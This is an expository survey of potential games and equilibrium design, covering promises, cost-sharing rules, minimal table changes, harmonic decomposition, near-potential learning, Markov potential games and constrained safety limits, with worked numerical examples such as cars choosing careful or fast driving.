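In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, restated in costs, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent alone on a provider has a cost of 0 if it is the fast one and 2 if it is the slow one. If the agents share a provider, each has a cost of 3 on the fast one or 4 on the slow one. The game has two pure equilibria, in which the agents choose different providers, but they may fail to coordinate. The interested party promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose fast, and agent 2 10 if both choose slow. Fast is now dominant for agent 1 and slow for agent 2, so they choose different providers and the party pays nothing. Promises of just over 1 to agent 1 and just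 over 4 to agent 2 would also have worked.

The same method solves the stag hunt, where learners often settled on hare. Suppose someone promises to pay 3 to any hunter who hunts stag while the other hunts hare. The cost of hunting stag alone falls from 4 to 1, below the cost of 2 when both hunt hare. Stag is now dominant, and if both hunters choose it, nobody collects the payment. The promise also moves the potential's lowest point from hare/hare to stag/stag.

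Promises are more expensive when the desired outcome is not an equilibrium. At careful/careful, each driver could save 1 by speeding up, so the authority must pay the two drivers a total of 2 per encounter for as long as they keep meeting. The toll achieved the same outcome for nothing because the authority could penalise speeding up instead of rewarding careful driving.

The party must know the cost tables and observe the players' actions, and the players must believe its promise, which may be hard to sustain if payment never falls due. Mistakes also cost the party money. If each hunter picks a hare by mistake 5% of the time, exactly one of them does so in 9.5% of hunts, and the insurance costs about 0.29 per hunt. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that if the party cannot see the players' private information, it cannot in general implement an equilibrium at zero cost.

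### Objectives written from scratch

A designer who programs the agents can write their objectives directly. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) models agents that choose resources such as roads or network links. Each resource creates a cost or benefit that depends on which agents use it, and a rule divides that cost or benefit among those agents.

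Two rules are especially common. The marginal contribution rule charges each agent the cost it adds to a resource, given the other agents using it. The Shapley value charges each agent the cost it would add on arrival if the agents arrived one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. The two rules give the following charges on the narrow road.

| Cars on the narrow road | Total delay there | Shapley charge per car | Marginal charge per car |
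|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 | 6 | 10 |

Under either rule, a car on the bypass has a charge of 7. The Shapley charges equal the delays the cars experience anyway, so all three still take the narrow road. Under the marginal rule, the third car would face a charge of 10 on the narrow road, so it stays on the bypass, which gives the lowest possible total delay.

With marginal charges, the total cost is an exact potential, so the best outcome is always an equilibrium and the price of stability is 1, though there may also be worse equilibria. Computing an agent's charge requires only the cost with and without that agent, while the Shapley value can require exponentially many such comparisons. But marginal charges may not add up to the actual cost. The two cars on the narrow road, for example, are charged a total of 12 for a delay of 8. This matters if the agents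 must share a real bill, but not if the charges are only numbers in a program.

Requiring the shares to add up to the total can make equilibria less efficient. In Marden and Wierman's example about sharing benefits, whatever weights a weighted Shapley rule gives the agents, there are games in which even the best equilibrium yields only half the possible benefit.

Earlier papers by Chen and colleagues and by Marden and Wierman showed that no rule could guarantee pure equilibria without creating a potential, but only for one particular cost or benefit function and for rules whose shares add up to the total. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues extended the result to every such function and dropped the requirement that shares add up. They proved that a rule guarantees a pure equilibrium in all games exactly when it is equivalent to a generalised weighted Shapley value, possibly applied to a different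 cost or benefit function. Agents can have different weights and priorities in this version of the Shapley value. All such rules produce weighted potential games or a slight variation on them.

For every rule outside this family, the proof builds a game with no pure equilibrium. One condition it establishes is consistency, which means that two agents that divide one joint contribution two to one must divide every other contribution they share in the same ratio. Splitting everything equally can fail because it may give a share to an agent that contributes nothing.

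The theorem concerns rules that guarantee a pure equilibrium in all games, meaning for every set of resources and every list of options that agents might have, with each resource's cost or benefit divided only among its users. It does not imply that an individual game with a pure equilibrium has a potential. It also does not apply when the designer knows that agents' options are limited. For example, when agents try to cover as many targets as possible and each can choose only one resource, Marden and Wierman found a rule outside the Shapley family that guarantees an equilibrium.

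### The smallest change to a table

The designer may instead start from an existing table and look for the smallest change that produces a chosen equilibrium. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for two-player zero-sum games, including Markov games. The designer may be a regulator who wants a fairer game or an attacker who wants to steer the players.

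Let C be player 1's cost table, so that player 2's costs are −C. The target is a pair of strategies p and q, which list the probabilities of player 1's rows and player 2's columns. If v is player 1's expected cost, the target is the only equilibrium exactly when two conditions hold. First, every action a player uses must do equally well, and every unused action must do strictly worse:

- (Cq)ᵢ = v for rows that player 1 uses, and (Cq)ᵢ > v for all other rows.
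- (pᵀC)ⱼ = v for columns that player 2 uses, and (pᵀC)ⱼ < v for all other columns.

Second, the equations that determine the probabilities must have only one solution. If C′ is the part of the table with only the used rows and columns, this means that the matrix

[ C′ −1 ]
[ 1ᵀ 0 ]

must be invertible, where 1 stands for a column of ones.

An invertible matrix is square, so both players must use the same number of actions. Suppose instead that player 1 mixes over two rows and player 2 over three columns. Player 2's three probabilities must satisfy only two equations: they must sum to one and make player 1 indifferent between its rows. They can therefore change slightly and still form an equilibrium, so the equilibrium is not unique. Wu and colleagues prove that equal numbers of actions are also sufficient, provided some value of v lies both strictly within the limits on the table's entries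 and in the range the designer wants.

A pure equilibrium always passes this test because each player uses one action. In a zero-sum game, it is then unique if its cell is strictly lower than the other entries in its column and strictly higher than the other entries in its row. If there were a second equilibrium, either player could switch to its strategy from that equilibrium and the result would still be an equilibrium, which the strict inequalities rule out. This argument does not extend to the stag hunt, which is not zero-sum and has two strict pure equilibria.

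With strict inequalities, a designer could keep shrinking the change without ever reaching a smallest one. Wu and colleagues therefore require every action unused in the target equilibrium to be worse by at least a safety gap ι. For a pure target, this means a player who deviates alone loses at least ι. A computer then finds the smallest change that meets these linear conditions. If necessary, the algorithm adds a tiny random multiple of a game like rock-paper-scissors, which makes the matrix invertible with probability 1 and keeps the target in equilibrium.

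In one test, Wu and colleagues changed the costs in a simplified version of the finger game Morra to make it fair. Player 1's original costs are −2 and −4 when the players match and 3 when they don't, which gives an average cost of 1/12 in equilibrium. The algorithm changed −2 to −2.04 and both 3s to 2.86. This kept the equilibrium strategies the same and made the average cost zero, up to rounding. On random tables with up to 512 actions per player, the algorithm took about 10 seconds on a laptop.

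For a Markov game, the designer applies the same conditions at every state and step, to a table that includes expected future costs. At each state and step, the players must use the same number of actions as each other. The designer must know how actions lead from state to state but cannot change these transitions, and the players must receive the modified costs exactly.

Wu and colleagues consider both a one-time cost to the designer for every entry changed and a continuing cost only for changed entries that the players reach. With a pure target, the designer can change only the cells around the target cell, so the continuing cost is zero. Monderer and Tennenholtz's promises likewise go unpaid, although their target had to be an equilibrium already. In Wu and colleagues' setting, the designer can also raise a player's cost, as with a toll.

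### Dominance without a potential

In an example from Wu and colleagues, two water companies share a spring. SpringRow has a filter that copes with pollution from one company but not from both, and SpringCol has no filter. If exactly one company pollutes, SpringRow wins the whole market. Otherwise they split it. After rescaling, SpringRow's costs are as follows, and SpringCol's are the opposite.

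| | SpringCol pollutes | SpringCol stays clean |
|---|---|---|
| **SpringRow pollutes** | 0 | −1 |
| **SpringRow stays clean** | −1 | 0 |

This is a form of matching pennies, and in its only equilibrium each company pollutes half the time. A government wants both to stay clean. With a safety gap of 0.01, the algorithm changes only the top-right entry, from −1 to 0.01. The government could do this by making SpringRow pay SpringCol 1.01 whenever SpringRow alone pollutes. Staying clean now strictly dominates polluting for both companies, and neither has to pay when both stay clean.

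The new game has no exact potential, since its four-cycle sum is −1.98 instead of zero. It doesn't need one, because the government wanted one particular outcome and made it dominant. An exact potential would also constrain how costs change between outcomes that the companies will never choose. But the smallest change leaves a small margin. If polluting alone is worth 0.02 more to SpringRow than the government thought, both companies staying clean is no longer an equilibrium.

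Making an action dominant can lead players to a chosen equilibrium even in a game with no potential of any kind. In the version of matching pennies with the option to walk away, players taking turns to make best replies could cycle through heads and tails forever. Suppose someone promises 4 to a player who walks away when the other does not. That player's cost falls from 2 to −2, which is lower than the cost of winning at heads or tails. Walking away is now dominant, so both players choose it once each has made a best reply, and nothing is owed once both have walked away. The table still contains the cycle through heads and tails, and each move in it still lowers the mover's cost, so the game lacks even a generalised ordinal potential.

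An exact potential, the goal of the 2025 algorithm for vector costs, is therefore only one way to secure a pure equilibrium. It protects against such loops, while dominance relies on players finding the dominant action, which not every learner does. Piliouras and colleagues construct no-regret algorithms whose players choose strictly dominated actions in every round. They selected these algorithms adversarially, so the result does not show that ordinary learners behave this way, but a no-regret guarantee alone does not rule it out.

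## 2010 to 2013: how far a game is from having a potential

The four-cycle test shows whether a game has an exact potential, but a game whose payoffs are off by only a rounding error fails it just as matching pennies does. In 2010, Candogan and colleagues found a way to measure how far a game is from having one. They proved that every finite game is the sum of three parts, only one of which prevents a potential.

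### Flows between outcomes

A game can be drawn as a graph with a point for every outcome and a line between any two outcomes that differ only in one player's action. Each line is labeled with the change in that player's cost when it switches from one action to the other. These numbers form a flow. They leave out how high the costs are, but they determine the equilibria, because a player only compares the costs of its own actions.

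In one version of the careful/fast game, player 1 gives collision risk a weight of 1 and player 2 gives it a weight of 3. The path starts with both cars careful and goes once around the square of four outcomes.

| Move | Change in mover's cost | Potential flow | Harmonic flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 speeds up** | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| **Player 2 speeds up** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Player 1 slows down** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
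| **Player 2 slows down** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The four-cycle sum is 2, or 0.5 per move. Subtracting 0.5 from each change leaves four numbers that add up to zero, so they are the changes in some function of the outcomes. That function is 1.5 when both cars are careful, 0 when only player 1 is fast, 0.5 when both are fast and 1 when only player 2 is fast. The 0.5 that circulates around the square is the harmonic flow, which enters and leaves each outcome in equal amounts.

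In larger games the loops overlap, so averaging around each one doesn't work. Candogan and colleagues instead choose the potential that minimizes the sum of squared differences between its changes and the game's flow. The remaining flow into each outcome then equals the remaining flow out of it, because otherwise changing the potential there would improve the fit. This is a graph version of the Helmholtz decomposition used in electromagnetism.

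Because of this balance, purely harmonic games rarely have a pure equilibrium. At any outcome of such a game, the changes in the moving player's cost add up to zero over all possible moves by single players. At a pure equilibrium none of these changes is negative, so they must all be zero, and every player is indifferent between all its actions. It is always an equilibrium for every player to choose each of its actions with equal probability. For two players with the same number of actions, this is almost always the only equilibrium, even if a mediator can recommend actions to them.

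### The formula for two players

To split the costs themselves, first remove the nonstrategic part, which depends only on what the other player does. For each action of the opponent, calculate a player's average cost over its own actions and subtract that average. Call the normalised tables A for player 1 and B for player 2. Every column of A and every row of B now adds up to zero. If both players have h actions, the other two parts are:

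- Potential part: S + Γ for player 1 and S − Γ for player 2
- Harmonic part: D − Γ for player 1 and Γ − D for player 2

Here S = (A + B)/2 and D = (A − B)/2. The entry of Γ in row i and column j is half the difference between the average of row i of A and the average of column j of B.

In the example, each player's average cost is 0.5 when the other is careful. When both are careful, each player's cost is 1, so each normalised cost is 0.5, S is 0.5 and D is 0. The first row of A averages 0.5 and the first column of B averages 0, so Γ is 0.25. So the potential part is 0.75 for player 1 and 0.25 for player 2, and the harmonic part is −0.25 for player 1 and 0.25 for player 2. The same calculation gives the other cells. Each entry below lists player 1's value first.

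| | Cost | Nonstrategic part | Potential part | Harmonic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both careful** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 |
| **Only player 2 fast** | 3, 0 | 2.5, 0.5 | 0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, −0.25 |
| **Only player 1 fast** | 0, 3 | 0.5, 3.5 | −0.75, −0.25 | 0.25, −0.25 |
| **Both fast** | 2, 4 | 2.5, 3.5 | −0.25, 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 |

The harmonic part is matching pennies with stakes of 0.25. In every game with two players and two actions each, the harmonic part is a version of matching pennies whose stakes are one eighth of the four-cycle sum.

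Rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes also splits into a harmonic part and a potential part. Suppose the loser pays 1 when rock meets paper, 2 when rock meets scissors and 3 when paper meets scissors. The harmonic part is ordinary rock-paper-scissors with the average stake of 2. The potential part gives each action a fixed cost of 2/3 for paper and −1/3 each for rock and scissors. With equal stakes, the potential part is zero.

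A game can also be split into S, in which both players have the same costs, and D, which is zero-sum. Candogan and colleagues point out that S can be much further from the game than its closest potential game is. The original careful/fast table, where both players give risk a weight of 1, has an exact potential, so its closest potential game is itself, and in it both players are fast. In S, each player's cost is the average of the two players' original costs, which is 1 when both are careful, 1.5 when one is fast and 2 when both are. Players with these costs would both be careful.

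### The closest potential game

Removing the harmonic part leaves the closest exact potential game and doesn't change the nonstrategic part. When both players have the same number of actions, "closest" means having the smallest adjustment size, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes to the tables. In the example, all eight entries change by 0.25, so the adjustment size is √0.5, or about 0.71.

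A designer can also look for the exact potential game that minimizes the largest error in any player's saving from a single move. A computer can find it reliably because any average of two exact potential games is another exact potential game. *Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2013) shows that weighted and ordinal potential games lack this property, which makes the closest game of either kind much harder to find.

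### Counting the conditions

Two tables with h actions per player contain 2h² numbers. These are the dimensions of the space of games, and the three parts divide them up:

| | Dimensions | h = 2 | h = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Potential part** | h² − 1 | 3 | 80 |
| **Nonstrategic part** | 2h | 4 | 18 |
| **Harmonic part** | (h − 1)² | 1 | 64 |
| **Total** | 2h² | 8 | 162 |

In a two-player game where each player has h actions, a potential has one value for each of the h² outcomes. Adding a constant to all these values doesn't change the game, so the potential contributes h² − 1 dimensions. The nonstrategic part has one number per player for each of the opponent's actions, which adds 2h dimensions. Exact potential games can have both parts, so they have h² + 2h − 1 dimensions in total. With nine actions each, that is 98 of the 162 dimensions in the space of all such two-player games.

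The remaining 64 dimensions correspond to 64 equalities that an exact potential game must satisfy, one for each independent loop of four moves. Szabó and Borsos (2015), in *Evolutionary potential games on lattices*, count these loops for three actions each. The graph has nine outcomes and 18 lines. Eight lines can connect all the outcomes without a loop, and each of the other ten closes one. Six of these ten loops can each lie within a single row or column, where only one player moves and that player's payoff changes always cancel. That leaves four loops, or (3 − 1)².

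If someone measures the costs with small random errors, the chance that all 64 equalities hold exactly is essentially zero. More players add more equalities. With three players and nine actions each, the formula of Candogan and colleagues gives 1,216 equalities in a space of 2,187 dimensions. A designer can still satisfy them all by writing the costs in a suitable form, such as own costs plus symmetric pairwise costs.

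A game without an exact potential can still have a pure equilibrium. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Rinott and Scarsini that the share of random games with a pure equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as the games grow. Almost none of these games has an exact potential.

### Equilibria under measurement error

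Suppose a designer's estimate of every cost is off by at most e. Write c for the true costs and ĉ for the estimates, and let a be a pure equilibrium of the estimated game. If player i alone changes its action, so that the outcome becomes b, then

cᵢ(a) − cᵢ(b) ≤ [ĉᵢ(a) + e] − [ĉᵢ(b) − e] = ĉᵢ(a) − ĉᵢ(b) + 2e ≤ 2e.

The last step holds because player i cannot save anything by leaving a in the estimated game. So in the true game, no player can save more than 2e by being the only one to leave a. Candogan and colleagues prove both this and the reverse, that an equilibrium of the true game is within 2e of being an equilibrium of the estimated game.

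Nobody can improve on this bound without further assumptions. Suppose the true game is matching pennies and the designer estimates every cost as zero, so that e is 1. Every outcome is an equilibrium of the estimated game, but in the true game the loser can always save 2 by switching. The true game has no pure equilibrium, so an approximate equilibrium need not be close to an exact one.

The guarantee is better if the estimated equilibrium is strict. Its margin is the smallest loss any player would take by switching actions while the others keep theirs. Payoff errors of at most e can reduce this loss by at most 2e, so the estimated equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the true game if e is less than half the margin.

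In the original careful/fast table, fast/fast has a margin of 1 and survives errors below 0.5. With a toll of 1.5 on fast cars, careful/careful has a margin of 0.5 and survives errors below 0.25. The government that kept the two water companies clean used a safety gap of 0.01, which protects its target only against errors below 0.005.

This rule requires no potential and applies to any number of players. But it does not guarantee that the equilibrium stays unique, because another outcome can become an equilibrium if no player's estimated saving from leaving it exceeds 2e. To rule this out, a designer must also check the savings at every other outcome.

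### Learning near a potential

An exact potential also rules out cycles of moves that each lower the mover's own cost. *Dynamics in near-potential games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2013) examines how much of this guarantee remains when a game is only close to having a potential. It compares the game with a nearby potential game and defines δ as the largest difference between the two games in what a player saves by a single move. If no cost entry differs by more than e between the games, δ is at most 2e.

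At each step, one randomly chosen player switches to an action that lowers its cost, or keeps its current action if no such action exists. In a game with m outcomes, play eventually stays among outcomes where no player can lower its cost by more than mδ by switching actions. If δ is zero, these outcomes are exactly the pure equilibria.

To see why, suppose play never settles and so must keep returning to some outcomes. Take a move between two of them that saves the mover an amount s. Play can return to the outcome before that move through further moves that each save the mover something, so the total saving around this loop is at least s. In the potential game, the savings around the same loop add up to zero. The loop has at most m moves, and each move's saving differs by at most δ between the two games, so s is at most mδ.

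Players in a near-potential game may therefore cycle forever, but only for small savings. In other games, a tiny change in costs can start a cycle with large savings. The 2013 paper gives the following example, restated here in terms of costs, where θ is a very small positive number.

| | Player 2 left | Player 2 right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 up** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 down** | −1, 0 | −θ, −2 |

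Players who take turns always end up at down/right, but this equilibrium has a margin of only θ. If player 1's cost there changes from −θ to θ, they cycle through all four outcomes forever, and player 2's cost falls by 2 in one of the moves. The game is not close to a potential game before or after this change, since the cost changes around the loop add up to about −4.

In a more favorable example, two employees each choose to work, shirk at the office or shirk at home. Each gets 90 if both work, and much less otherwise. If both shirk in the same place, one gets 1 and the other gets −1. Replacing the 1 and −1 with zeros turns the game into a potential game, with δ = 1. With this δ and nine outcomes, play ends where nobody can gain more than 9 by switching. The only such outcome is for both to work.

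Candogan and colleagues get similar results for other learning rules. With log-linear learning, the only outcome that persists as the noise approaches zero is that both employees work. In fictitious play, where each player makes a best reply to how often the other has chosen each action in the past, each employee ends up working at least 88% of the time.

The guarantee weakens quickly as tables grow. When two agents have nine actions each, m is 81. If the true game differs from a potential game by up to e, the learning bound is 162e, compared with 2e for an equilibrium the designer calculates. The learning bound covers the worst case, a cycle through every outcome, but it may be larger than any cost in the table. The companion paper, *Near-Potential Games*, extends the approach to continuous time and continuous actions, and later work extends it to Markov games.

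The 2013 bound also assumes that players move one at a time. Bichler and colleagues tested players who all learn at once. They score a game by dividing the size of its potential flow by the sum of the sizes of its potential and harmonic flows, where size means the square root of the sum of squares. Matching pennies scores 0 and the prisoner's dilemma scores 1. The careful/fast game with different weights on risk scores √3/(√3 + 1), or about 0.63.

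Bichler and colleagues generated a million random games for each combination of number of players and number of actions. Larger games had lower scores on average. They then ran a learning rule similar to the exponential version of multiplicative weights on games with scores across the range. Learning rarely converged in games that scored below 0.4 and mostly converged in those above 0.6. According to *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024), purely harmonic games have best-reply paths that never end. Bichler and colleagues also cite a proof that exponential-weights learning never converges in such games but keeps returning close to earlier states.

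No single cutoff on the score marks where learning starts to converge in every game. Bichler and colleagues mixed the potential and harmonic parts of five auctions and contests in different proportions. The score at which learning began to converge differed among the five, and in each it was the score at which a strict pure equilibrium appeared. A designer who can search the payoff table for strict pure equilibria will learn more from that search than from the score.

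### Pareto optimality without a change in behavior

The nonstrategic part has no influence on equilibria or on these learning results, but it can completely change which outcomes are jointly Pareto optimal. Candogan and colleagues prove that if a game has a pure equilibrium, someone can change only its nonstrategic part so that the pure equilibria become exactly the jointly Pareto optimal outcomes. (Their theorem does not mention the condition, but it is necessary because every finite game has at least one Pareto optimal outcome.)

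The proof adjusts each player's costs by an amount that depends only on the other players' actions, so nobody's incentives change. If the others' actions are part of some equilibrium, the proof subtracts the player's cost at that equilibrium from its costs for all its own actions. The player then has a cost of zero at the equilibrium and at least zero for every other action. If the others' actions are not part of any equilibrium, the proof adds a constant large enough to make all the player's costs positive.

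Every player now has a cost of zero at every equilibrium, and no cost anywhere is negative. Any outcome where all players have a cost of zero must be an equilibrium, because no player could lower their cost by switching. So at every outcome that is not an equilibrium, at least one player has a positive cost. Every equilibrium is better for that player and no worse for anyone else.

In the original careful/fast table, a simpler change is enough. Add 2 to a player's cost whenever the other player is careful:

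| | Player 2 careful | Player 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 careful** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Player 1 fast** | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |

Going fast still saves a driver 1, whatever the other does, so both drivers still go fast. But fast/fast is now the only jointly Pareto-optimal outcome, whereas before it was the only one that wasn't. An addition of less than 2 would not be enough. With 1.5, for example, a driver who goes fast while the other is careful would have a cost of 1.5, and fast/fast would be worse for that driver.

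The number 2 is also the harm that a fast car does to the other car. In the original table, a driver's average cost over its own two actions is 0.5 when the other driver is careful and 2.5 when the other is fast. This difference is the entire effect that one driver has on the other, and it lies in the nonstrategic part of the game. Adding 2 to a driver's cost when the other driver is careful cancels the difference, so the driver's adjusted cost is 3 for being careful and 2 for being fast, whatever the other driver does.

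The comparison would be correct if the added 2 were a real charge, because the drivers would then be worse off at careful/careful. But if the 2 is only a number in the cars' software, careful/careful would still be better for both cars. An algorithm that adjusts costs can therefore produce a Pareto optimal equilibrium without reducing any delay or danger. A designer has to compare the outcomes using the original costs to find out whether the cars are better off.

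## 2018 to 2026: costs that depend on a changing state

A fixed cost table describes one encounter. In a Markov game, where actions also affect the next state, players compare policies instead of single actions. A policy lists the probability of each action in each state, and its cost is the expected total over time. Later costs usually count less, with a cost t steps from now multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

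A Markov potential game has one function Φ that tracks these totals. Write Vᵢ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for player i's expected total cost from state s when it uses policy πᵢ and the others use π₋ᵢ. For every player, every state and every two policies πᵢ and πᵢ′ of that player, the function must satisfy

Vᵢ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s, πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s, πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ).

This is the 1996 definition with policies in place of actions. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that every such game with finitely many states and actions has an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. Lin and colleagues' existence theorem for multi-objective Markov games doesn't guarantee such an equilibrium.

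*Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (Valcarcel Macua, Zazo and Zazo, 2018) studied policies that respond to the current state and have adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Some earlier work on these games had each player fix a sequence of actions in advance, which works poorly when chance affects what happens next. If the game has a potential, a designer can find an equilibrium by solving a single control problem in which one planner controls all the players and minimizes the potential. The solution is an equilibrium only among the policies that the chosen network can represent.

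### A potential in every state is not enough

Suppose two players each choose left or right, at no cost. If their choices match, they move to a state where player 1's cost is 0 and player 2's is 1, whatever they do there. If their choices differ, they move to a state where the costs are 1 and 0. In all three states the costs are the same for every action, so each state's table has an exact potential. The total costs, without discounting, are:

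| | Player 2 left | Player 2 right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 left** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Player 1 right** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to differ, so the whole game is matching pennies. Its four-cycle sum is 4, and it has no pure equilibrium.

The costs in the two final states are entirely nonstrategic. In a fixed table, nonstrategic costs never affect a player's choice, but here every choice depends on them because the players' actions determine which table comes next. A designer who checks each state's table for a potential will miss this effect.

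Leonardos and colleagues give a version of the game that never ends. Two players stay in their current state if their actions match and move to the other state if they don't. One player does better in the first state and the other in the second, regardless of their actions. If either player picks an action without randomising, the other can respond with an action that leads to its own preferred state.

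A game can lack an exact potential even when the players' interests are not opposed. In another example, two players who both benefit from coordinating stay in a state only while both choose a particular action. Part of each player's cost in that state depends only on the other's action, but over time this part is multiplied by how long they are expected to stay, which both players influence. The game therefore has no exact potential, although Leonardos and colleagues find an ordinal one.

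Zhang, Ren and Li (2021), in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, use a prisoner's dilemma whose costs are exactly those of the careful/fast table. The table is the same in every round, but the state records whether both players were careful in the round before. Consider a conditional policy that is careful if both were careful last time and fast otherwise. With γ = 0.95, an accurate record and a start in the "both careful" state, four changes of policy lead back to where they began:

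| Change of policy | Mover's total cost before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: always fast → conditional** | 38 | 20 |
| **Player 2: conditional → always careful** | 20 | 20 |
| **Player 1: conditional → always fast** | 20 | 0 |
| **Player 2: always careful → conditional** | 60 | 41 |

The movers save 57 in total, but this total would be zero if the game had an exact potential. The game has no ordinal potential either, because three of the moves lower the mover's cost and none raises it.

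These drivers benefit from the game no longer having a potential. The single-round game has only the bad equilibrium, but with the record, there is also an equilibrium in which both use the conditional policy and stay careful. A driver who speeds up gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later round, which leaves the driver worse off if γ is above 1/2. Zhang, Ren and Li simulated learners who started out careful 60 to 100% of the time after a careful round. About 48% of runs reached the careful equilibrium when the record was wrong 10% of the time, compared with 66% when it was wrong 5% of the time and 77% when it was wrong 1% of the time.

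A Markov potential game can also contain a state that has no potential. In a third example from Leonardos and colleagues, the players start in a zero-sum state. In the next step, each player receives what the other has just received, scaled up to offset the discounting. Gains and losses cancel over the two steps, so neither player cares who wins the zero-sum round. They then move to an ordinary potential game and return to the zero-sum state at random, regardless of their actions.

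A game with a potential in every state is a Markov potential game if the players' actions do not affect which state comes next, but then it is only a series of separate encounters. Zhang, Ren and Li give a condition closer to driving. Each player has a local state, such as its position, that only its own actions change, and its policy depends only on that state. The game is then a Markov potential game if each player's cost is a common function plus a term that depends only on the others' states and actions. Costs have this form when each player's cost is its own cost plus symmetric pairwise costs. The result doesn't cover a car that brakes because another car is close, since its policy depends on the other car's position.

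### What independent learners reach

In a Markov potential game, players can find an equilibrium without knowing Φ or one another's costs. In independent policy-gradient learning, each player estimates how its total cost would change if it slightly raised or lowered each of its action probabilities. All the players then shift their probabilities slightly in the direction that lowers their own costs, adjusting them so that they still sum to one. Because a small change in one player's policy changes its cost and Φ equally, the players' combined shifts amount to one step of gradient descent on Φ.

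They stop where no small change by any player helps. Such a point is an equilibrium here, although in general a large change might still help. When the other policies are fixed, each player faces an ordinary single-agent problem, where a policy that no small change can improve is already the best one. This requires every state to have a positive chance of occurring, since a player learns nothing about states it never visits.

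Players are within ε of an equilibrium when none of them could save more than ε by changing only its own policy. Leonardos and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed to get this close grows at most like 1/ε² if players know their gradients exactly, and like 1/ε⁶ if they estimate them from experience. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 4 in the first case and by 64 in the second. Zhang, Ren and Li get the same exponents with a different way of estimating the gradients. Their bound grows with the sum of the players' numbers of actions, while a central planner's grows with the product. For ten players with nine actions each, the sum is 90 and the product is about 3.5 billion. But the planner finds the best joint policy, while the independent learners only find an equilibrium.

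These worst-case bounds are too large to guide practice. For eight players with four actions each, two states, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the formula for exact gradients gives about 10¹⁵ updates even with its remaining constants set to 1. One of these constants, the mismatch coefficient, compares how often a policy visits a state with how often play starts there. If play is equally likely to start in any of a million states, the coefficient can be close to a million.

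The experiments are more encouraging. Leonardos and colleagues had eight agents choose among four locations, with each agent preferring a crowd. If more than four chose the same location, all eight entered a costly "distancing" state, which they could leave only by spreading out two to a location. In all ten runs, the agents learned to split evenly between the two best locations, and to spread out if they ever reached the distancing state. The learning steps were about 10,000 times larger than the theory allows. With steps ten times larger still, learning no longer converged consistently, so agents that all adjust at once can still overshoot.

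Where learners end up depends on where they start. Zhang, Ren and Li prove that every strict equilibrium is a local minimum of Φ, so learners who start near one move toward it. An equilibrium in which every player gives every action a positive probability in every state is a saddle point, so a small change can move learners away from it. Zhang, Ren and Li found 13 strict equilibria in a coordination game between two players whose costs are always equal. Each equilibrium had a different total cost, and learners reached different ones from different starting points.

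None of this makes the result jointly Pareto optimal. For example, the careful/fast game is a Markov potential game when played in a single state without a record, but its learners reach fast/fast.

### Safety as a limit instead of a cost

A constrained Markov potential game can express a cap on risk, which a weighted sum cannot. In *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Alatur, He and colleagues (2023) give the players a safety cost, such as the number of collisions, and require its expected total to stay below a limit. The limit applies to the joint policy because whether one car's manoeuvre causes a collision depends on what the other cars do. An equilibrium is a safe joint policy from which no player can lower its own cost by switching to another policy that keeps the group within the limit. The safe joint policy with the lowest potential is always an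 equilibrium.

With a single agent, a designer can replace the limit with a penalty and adjust its weight until the agent complies. Alatur and colleagues show that this can fail with two agents. In their example, restated here in costs and with names added for the actions, both players have the same delay, and the expected risk must not exceed 1/2.

| | Player 2 careful | Player 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
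| **Player 1 careful** | delay 1, risk 0 | delay 2, risk 0 |
| **Player 1 fast** | delay 2, risk 0 | delay 0, risk 1 |

If the penalty for each unit of risk is below 1, the best joint choice is for both players to be fast, which carries twice the permitted risk. If it is above 1, the best choice is for both to be careful, with a delay of 1. At exactly 1, the two choices tie, and an algorithm may return the unsafe one. No value of the penalty produces the best safe policy, in which each player is fast with probability √½, or about 71%. That policy has a risk of exactly 1/2 and an expected delay of about 0.91.

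The penalty method fails because it implicitly assumes that the players can act on the same coin toss. If both were careful on heads and fast on tails, the risk would also be 1/2 but the delay would be only 0.5. Players who randomise independently can't do this, because they sometimes choose different actions. A single agent avoids the problem because it can always coordinate with itself.

A shared limit also makes it dangerous for players to learn at the same time. Suppose each player in this game is fast half the time, so the risk is 1/4. Either player could lower its expected delay by always being fast. If only one did so, the risk would rise to 1/2, which is still allowed, but if both did so at once, it would rise to 1, which exceeds the limit.

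Alatur and colleagues avoid this by letting only one player change its policy at a time. The players start from a safe joint policy. In each round, every player works out its best safe policy with the others' policies fixed, and the player that can reduce its cost the most switches. The process stops when no player can reduce its cost by more than about ε. Each switch lowers the potential by more than ε/2, so with n players, H steps per game and costs of at most 1 per step, the process takes at most 2nH/ε rounds. The result is an equilibrium but not necessarily the best safe one.

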